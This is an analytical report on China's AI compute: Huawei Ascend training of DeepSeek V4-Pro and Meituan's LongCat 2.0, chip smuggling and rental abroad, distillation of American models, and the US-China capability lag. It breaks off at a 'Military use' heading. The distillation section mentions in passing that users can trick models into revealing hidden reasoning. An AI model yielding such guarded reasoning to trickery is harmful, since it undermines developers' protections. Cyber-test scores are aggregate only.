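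The team first measured where the time went, and in one profile communication took up 52% of it. Each half of a 910C has its own 64 gigabytes of memory, and software treats the halves as separate devices. To fit V4-Pro into this memory, the original recipe split each layer across four devices, which constantly had to combine their partial results. The team split the attention layers across two devices instead of four and stopped splitting individual experts.

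This required more memory per device, so the engineers freed some by moving the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory. The optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, keeps three 32-bit numbers for each one. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is about 19 terabytes, enough to fill 300 of these devices. While a device updates one portion of the parameters, it loads the data for the next and sends back the data for the previous one, so most of the transfer time adds no delay.

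They also gave each device several small groups of layers instead of one large group, so that devices spent less time waiting for work from earlier layers. They rejected DualPipe, the scheduling method DeepSeek had developed for V3, because it needed too much memory and addressed a communication bottleneck they did not have. Sending tokens to experts took about as long as the computation on V3's H800s, but it accounted for only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's system because the links between chips were fast.

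The remaining work was on the kernels. The backward pass of V4's attention took 17% of computing time, but the units that do its arithmetic were active for only about a tenth of that and spent the rest waiting for data and for instructions about which entries to read. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, including 40,063 that only converted numbers between formats. The team merged many of the small kernels so data could stay on the chip between operations. For the most complex kernels, it used an AI agent called AuraKernel, which rewrites a kernel, tests whether the result is correct and faster, and keeps the improvements.

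The training also raised V4-Pro's average score on four tests of operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, from 70.16% to 77.33%. The paper therefore shows that 910Cs can do useful full-parameter training on one of China's largest models, at a utilization close to the 35% to 39% that DeepSeek achieved with V3.

The fine-tuning work leaves open whether Chinese chips could have pre-trained V4-Pro. The team started from DeepSeek's finished model, trained it further on texts about operations research, and then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples. DeepSeek's pre-training started from random parameters and used 33 trillion tokens. The training error jumped suddenly during that run, and going back to an earlier saved copy did not stop the jumps from recurring. A run of that length also gives rare hardware faults many more chances to do damage.

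Computing speed alone would not rule out pre-training V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. At the utilization the Shenzhen team achieved, 16,000 of these chips could repeat the model's pre-training in about 26 days if nothing went wrong and the method worked equally well on that many chips. Those are large assumptions, as the failed run of 2025 shows.

### LongCat 2.0 and pre-training on 50,000 Chinese chips

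The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Huawei had already reported training its own Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips at about 30% utilization, but LongCat's training run was much larger, and Meituan, unlike Huawei, does not sell the chips.

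LongCat uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Pre-training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Not established; probably Nvidia |
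| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | More than 50,000 Chinese chips |

Meituan's run was therefore about as large as V4-Pro's. Cunningham estimates that it took about 1.7 million chip-days, or just over a month on 50,000 chips. That implies each chip averaged about 69 trillion useful operations a second, counting time lost to failures, compared with about 385 trillion for each H800 that DeepSeek used to train V3. At those rates, 50,000 of Meituan's chips would do the work of roughly 9,000 H800s.

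Meituan did not name the chip, but it said each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and points to the older 910B, which has 64.

That conclusion is too firm, because Meituan may have counted each half of a 910C as one accelerator, as the Shenzhen team did. Meituan's server grouping also fits the 910C. Its units had up to 48 servers, which with eight 910Cs each would contain 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. If Meituan did count halves, its 50,000 accelerators were about 25,000 complete 910Cs.

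Like DeepSeek, Meituan adapted its model to the hardware. It gave 135 billion parameters to a table that stores common token patterns, so the chips could look them up instead of computing them. It divided the work among the chips in six ways, and it says that grouping the servers raised training speed by about 30%. Meituan also says the run finished without any unrecoverable jump in the model's error and without going back to an earlier saved copy. Its software made calculations exactly repeatable and checked memory for random errors, which would help engineers catch a faulty chip before it damaged the model.

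Meituan did not disclose how long the run took, what utilization the chips achieved, how often they failed or how much time went to saving and restarting. These numbers determine the cost of training on Chinese chips. A cluster that worked productively 75% of the time would finish almost twice as fast as one that did so 40% of the time, and Cunningham considers both figures plausible.

LongCat 2.0 performs below the leading models in independent tests, about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its training data and design could explain the gap as easily as its chips, since V4-Pro used about the same amount of computation. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

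### Huawei's software and DeepSeek's contributions

Software may explain much of the difference between the failed run of 2025 and the results of 2026. Developers rarely program a chip directly. CUDA gives Nvidia's customers ready-made kernels, tools for writing new ones, and years of published code. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which it began open-sourcing in August 2025.

Software can matter more than the choice of chip, at least for a while. AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second for each user on the day V4 came out. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers made the same hardware more than 100 times as fast within 26 days. Nvidia's software had problems too. Its TensorRT-LLM program used the wrong layer size for V4-Pro and for over a week could produce corrupted answers without crashing. But Nvidia customers could use two other programs that worked immediately, and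 having such alternatives is a large part of CUDA's advantage.

New kernels are harder to write for Ascend. The 910C applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, while CUDA programmers write code for a single thread and the chip runs thousands of threads together. Programmers therefore have to rethink a CUDA kernel before moving it to a 910C. The Ascend 950 supports both styles, which should make the work easier.

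On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was publishing programming tools it had developed with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). It released Ascend support for five of its own software projects, including DeepGEMM (matrix multiplication), DeepEP (sending tokens to experts) and FlashMLA (attention). It also released Ascend support for TileLang, an open-source language whose developer community it works with. A programmer describes a kernel in general terms in TileLang, and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. DeepSeek had already written most of V4's kernels in TileLang, so it could move them to Ascend without starting again.

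Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship between the two companies as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy enough Nvidia chips. They consider Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* is more cautious, arguing that V4 gives Huawei a serious workload for improving CANN, but does not show that CANN has caught up with CUDA or that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the best models.

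The Shenzhen team's results support the cautious view for training. With the public recipe, a customer would have got about a third of the speed that specialists later reached, and most companies do not have such specialists. For inference, DeepInfer narrows this gap, since anyone can now use the code DeepSeek runs in its own service. Chu (2026) notes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that Ascend users previously had to adapt software written for CUDA themselves, which was difficult and brought slow returns.

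AI may also reduce the value of CUDA's head start. If agents such as AuraKernel can write good Ascend kernels, Huawei needs fewer experts to catch up. For now, though, AI models are trained on far more CUDA code than Ascend code, and the Shenzhen team had to build special tests and planning tools to make its agent useful.

### Plans to train V5 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek reportedly plans to build a large cluster of Ascend 950DTs and to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips in 2027. The plan would reverse the decision it made in 2025, when it kept Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Huawei's only for inference.

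DeepSeek has not published V5's size, but the hardware it might need can be roughly estimated from Kimi K3, a recent model from the Beijing company Moonshot that uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it trained on. Assuming 35 trillion, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could pre-train such a model in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. To finish in 90 days, DeepSeek would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs.

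A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about a sixth of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and many of those may not arrive until 2027. DeepSeek would also need the cluster for much longer than the final training run. Cunningham suggests that a final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's computing, because researchers must first test designs and data on smaller models. If DeepSeek did all of this work on Ascend chips, it would have fewer left to serve its users, the task at which the chips compare best with Nvidia's.

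## Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation

DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Chinese chips, but Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI found that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still rely mainly on Nvidia. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips are good, because its developer may have bought Nvidia chips legally, used smuggled ones or rented them abroad, and may have trained the model partly on answers from American models.

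Training a single model does not take many foreign chips. Cunningham's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 implies that 5,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory pre-train such a model in about 50 days. One rented cluster of that size could produce a leading model even if China's own chips were poor.

### How much of China's computing power is foreign

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the fullest public count and covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025. It converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

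| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

About two-thirds of the total is foreign. ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power Chinese companies needed to train and serve their models, and again got about 2.8 million. This only slightly supports the first estimate, because the second involved a lot of guesswork.

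Even the Chinese-made share is partly foreign. It includes 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two logic dies each, and 600,000 910Bs, which have one. Together they need 1.9 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei had received from TSMC.

### Chips bought legally

Nvidia and AMD report their sales, so legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate.

| Chip | Units sold to China | H100-equivalents |
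|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The H20 makes up almost half of the legal total, but this measure understates its value for serving users. China's H20s together have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

The count leaves out the H200, which Nvidia can now sell to China with case-by-case approval. King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 H200s. Six customers buying the maximum would roughly double China's legal purchases.

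### Smuggled chips

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, which supply a large network of resellers. A smuggler typically orders servers through a front company outside China, and brokers then move them into the country. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so dealers can advertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

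Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power located in China. It combines two estimates:

- For the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was 530,000.
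- For the Chinese market, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and arrived at 700,000.

The main uncertainty is the share of smuggled chips that investigators and journalists find. Epoch AI's median assumption is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same evidence would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at an 80% rate.

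Both estimates build on earlier work by CNAS, so ChinaTalk's lower figure is not an independent check. A single case can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused people linked to the American server maker Supermicro of smuggling.

That case and one other account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived and suggests that at least half of the total did. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors by putting manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

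The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the inventory gap does not show where they went. A plea deal provides firmer evidence for a much smaller shipment of 1,776 H100s, handled by the company Hao Global.

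Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which would take more than two years to pre-train a model like K3. They would be more useful for experiments or for serving users.

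White House science adviser Michael Kratsios in July 2026 accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s and using more of the chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not say how many chips Moonshot had acquired or used.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips from a foreign cloud company or install its own servers in a foreign data centre. Its engineers control the training run from China and download the finished model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described these arrangements as open and legal under the rules in force that May. In December 2025, for example, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts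 of five to seven years.

Renting became more attractive after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese companies had steadily moved more training abroad since then. Carnegie concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

The chips in a large training run exchange most of their data with each other, inside the same site, so a rented data centre's distance from China matters little once the training data are there. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for such runs because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but that reason is unconvincing.

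Estimates of how many chips Chinese customers rent vary widely because cloud companies do not publish the figures. ChinaTalk started with known projects, the largest being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. King set a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents from reported deals. King's upper bound of 9 million is all the chips that cloud companies owned minus those reserved for American AI labs. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, since the upper one assumes that Chinese customers rent every available chip.

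In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a newer estimate that attributed about 24% of Chinese AI companies' computing power to rental abroad and 22% to smuggling, as 정 (2026) reported in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The article's headline gives the sum, 46%, as the share of China's computing power that depends on Nvidia, but that leaves out the Nvidia chips China bought legally.

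The institute also projected what would have happened without the new US rule on remote use:

| H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

If China lost all its rented chips and nothing else changed, its computing power would still grow by about 30% in 2027, instead of 91%. The loss would most hurt developers that had planned to train their next models abroad.

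### What Chinese labs expect to lose

Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its pace depended only on computing power, Moonshot would be getting at least half of its computing power from abroad. The forecast also suggests that the company does not expect Chinese chips to fill the gap quickly.

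Moonshot has already given up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It has also looked in Europe, mainly for chips to serve users, though it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

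Another Beijing developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). These orders will help Huawei and its competitors, but they are weak evidence that Chinese chips have improved, because the buyers are responding to a threat to their Nvidia supply.

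### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on the answers, without needing the teacher's parameters. Companies routinely use the method to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies allegedly using it on American models without permission.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of distillation in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that the practice has since spread from academic research into industry.

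CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a teacher can also find errors in training data, or grade the student's attempts at tasks that a simple program cannot check, such as rewriting a large piece of software. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Many American companies therefore hide their models' reasoning, although users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

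Distillation works best for skills that the developer can target with questions, such as programming or mathematics. It cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the student model still needs broad knowledge from its own pre-training. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that the abilities distillation transfers may not hold up over time.

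Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these messages contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated were in the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1, but only about 1% of the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train V4-Pro.

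The direct saving in computation is small. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a developer used its own model with 100 billion active parameters to write 400 billion tokens, the work would take:

2 × 100 billion × 400 billion = 8 × 10²² operations

That is about 0.3% of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations Cunningham estimates for K3's pre-training. The share of chip time would be larger, as it was when R1 generated its practice answers.

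Distillation saves the developer more computation if its own model usually fails. Suppose that model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, while an American model solves it the first time. The developer would need to generate 100 times as many tokens to collect the same number of good answers, which would take about a third as much computation as K3's pre-training. Distillation moves that work to American chips. It can also spare the developer some experiments on which examples and training methods work.

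Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation saves. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is not enough either, because Chinese models' relative strength in programming and science fits the use of distillation but may also reflect more effort by their developers in those subjects.

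### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

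Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints. The Chinese embassy called a White House memo in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

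The US official also said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence fits the second view better. For instance, distillation cannot explain how cheaply DeepSeek pre-trained V3, because the savings came mainly from the model's design. But Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation matters for at least some new models, and the companies would be unlikely to run such large distillation campaigns if they gained nothing from them.

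Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and K3 came out about five weeks later. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training.

### Evidence that would show better Chinese chips

The most direct evidence would be a full account of a training run on Chinese chips, including the duration, utilization and failure rate that Meituan left out for LongCat. If the developer also named the type of chip and the stage of training, outsiders could compare the chips with Nvidia's. The comparison would be stronger if the model matched the best American models.

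Release dates will provide another test after the grace period for data centres abroad ends in February 2027. If Moonshot still kept to its six-month schedule, it might have replaced the rented chips with Chinese ones, but it might instead have used smuggled chips or many small rentals. Evidence that Moonshot had received a large Ascend cluster would help rule out the other explanations.

Black-market prices would also help show whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that smuggled Nvidia chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would have less reason to pay this premium if Chinese chips became good substitutes. A lower premium would be convincing evidence of that only if smuggling had not increased, since a larger supply would also lower prices.

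Researchers could separate distillation from independent progress by watching whether Chinese models keep improving at the same rate after American companies block access to their models or hide more of the models' reasoning. If they did, they would probably not depend much on distillation. A Chinese model that could do something no American model could do would be stronger evidence of independent progress, because its developer could not have copied that ability from an American model. Neither result would show whose chips the developer had used.

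## How far the strategic balance has changed

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but American companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese companies. How far the balance has shifted therefore depends on whether it is measured by model performance or computing power.

| Part of the balance | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chinese companies: about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Nvidia alone will make about 23 million this year | Growing in China, but the absolute gap is widening |
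| Lag of the best Chinese model | Estimates since May 2026 mostly between 3 and 9 months | Shrank until October 2026, then probably grew |
| Ability to run AI widely | An Ascend 950DT does 33–42% of the work of what is probably an Nvidia Blackwell chip | Improving, but chips are scarce |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | About two-thirds of China's computing power was foreign at the end of 2025 | Falling, partly because US rules cut the supply |
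| Military use | Tenders and patents mention DeepSeek, Huawei and Nvidia; the scale is unknown | Growing |

### Total computing power

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters put about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips, and Chinese clusters are harder to find. It also counted chips by location, so a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

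The Institute for Progress projects that Chinese companies will have computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, including rented chips. Nvidia will make five times that much in 2026 alone. Some of Nvidia's output will reach Chinese users, but most will not.

China's total could almost double in 2027 if its companies kept their rented chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028, so the absolute gap would still widen.

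### The lag between the best models

Since 2023, American companies have built every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the lag in a similar way. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty δ together. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

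p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) converts the results to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro could solve half of a set of equally hard tasks, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93%. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

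On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. Much of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek did not use, some of them private. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so private tests are better evidence of general ability.

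Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed China's AI gap with the US in July 2026. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimated that the lag, previously six to nine months, had fallen to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

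These estimates differ partly because K3 was much stronger at some tasks than at others. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 led a human-preference ranking of front-end programming (building the visible part of a website). But it lagged far behind on the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, solving only about 39% of them. British and American government testers also found a large gap in hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table combines The Decoder's scores with the hacking results that Woodward and Rogoyski report.

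| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end programming, preference score | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not get the same results from them.

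Since October the evidence has pointed towards a wider gap. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis revised the index, adding more private tests and harder software and science tasks. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that by December 6, K3.1 Pro had fallen from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

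K3.1 Pro could have fallen without getting worse. The new tests may have exposed a gap that the old ones hid, and American companies released stronger models in the meantime. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. In April, Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, a record low on its measure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. A percentage also depends on the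 test questions. Two models that score 96% and 98% differ by only 2 percentage points, but the first makes twice as many mistakes.

Measuring the lag in months is also imperfect, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when the leaders are improving faster. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace.

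### Why a large computing gap can produce a short lag

A developer that trains a model several months after the leader needs much less computing power to match it. SemiAnalysis cited estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. For a lag of eight months, these rates imply:

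- Better methods reduce the computation needed to match the leader's old model by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5.
- The leader's spending on its newest model has meanwhile grown by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.
- The follower can therefore match the old model with 4 to 6 times less than the leader now spends.

By the same calculation, each tenfold disadvantage in computing power per model would put a developer another 10 to 13 months behind the leader, so one with a hundredth of the leader's computing power per model would be about two years behind.

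The calculation uses spending as a measure of computation and assumes the follower learns the leader's methods immediately. Published research, hired engineers and distillation make that assumption more realistic. The follower also spends less on failed experiments, because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

National chip totals also exaggerate the disadvantage for any one model. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together have the equivalent of millions of H100s, and the best developers can get more than their share. This is why China's models can be months behind even though Epoch AI considers its chips three to four years behind Nvidia's.

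### When more computing power matters

The number of chips matters most when a country wants to run many AI tasks at once. Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Pro could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day. If each agent working on a large software project read and wrote 100 million tokens a day, those chips could support 31,000 to 48,000 agents. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many agents with the same model.

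Research needs many chips for a similar reason. Suppose a company must run 200 experiments to find a better training method, and each experiment uses 1,000 chips for a day. This would take 20 days with 10,000 chips and two days with 100,000. Even if both companies had equally good researchers, the one with more chips would find the method sooner and start on the next problem.

This advantage could grow if AI takes over more of the research. Chinese labs' many skilled researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods. But if AI agents do most of the work, the number of agents a lab can run becomes more important relative to its number of employees. METR thought Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research was probably the main reason its models were improving faster, although other causes are possible.

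Qi, who reported the December scores, argues that this could turn a steady lag into a growing one, because a better model would help its developer build the next. Qi also notes that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened.

### Running AI across an economy

China can now serve leading models on its own chips, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes far more capacity than running one company's service. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM will equal 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, measured by total memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the chip specification that matters most for generating answers.

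Efficient models get more work out of that capacity. CAISI compared the cost of running V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But some newer models from OpenAI and Google combine greater ability with low costs, so Chinese developers may be losing part of their price advantage.

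Chinese models can also spread abroad without Chinese chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' parameters, so foreign companies can run the models on Nvidia hardware in their own data centres. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. US patents almost never mention these models, perhaps because company lawyers prefer not to disclose them.

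American policy has given other countries a reason to consider open Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A government that has downloaded an open Chinese model does not face that risk, although later versions may not be open and the US could discourage use of the model.

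### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Huawei is replacing foreign memory faster than China is replacing foreign computing power as a whole. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 relied on South Korean HBM. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 990,000, or two-thirds, could use Chinese memory if the memory in the 950PR is Chinese. Huawei achieved much of this change by accepting slower memory in the 950PR.

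China's deeper dependence is on foreign chipmaking machines. A Chinese fab can replace many foreign etchers with Chinese ones, but SMIC still needs ASML's lithography scanners, and the EUV prototype in Shenzhen is years from production. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, since TSMC makes Nvidia's dies in Taiwan and South Korean companies make most of the memory. Those suppliers are in friendly countries, but a war over Taiwan could stop much of Nvidia's production.

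### Military use

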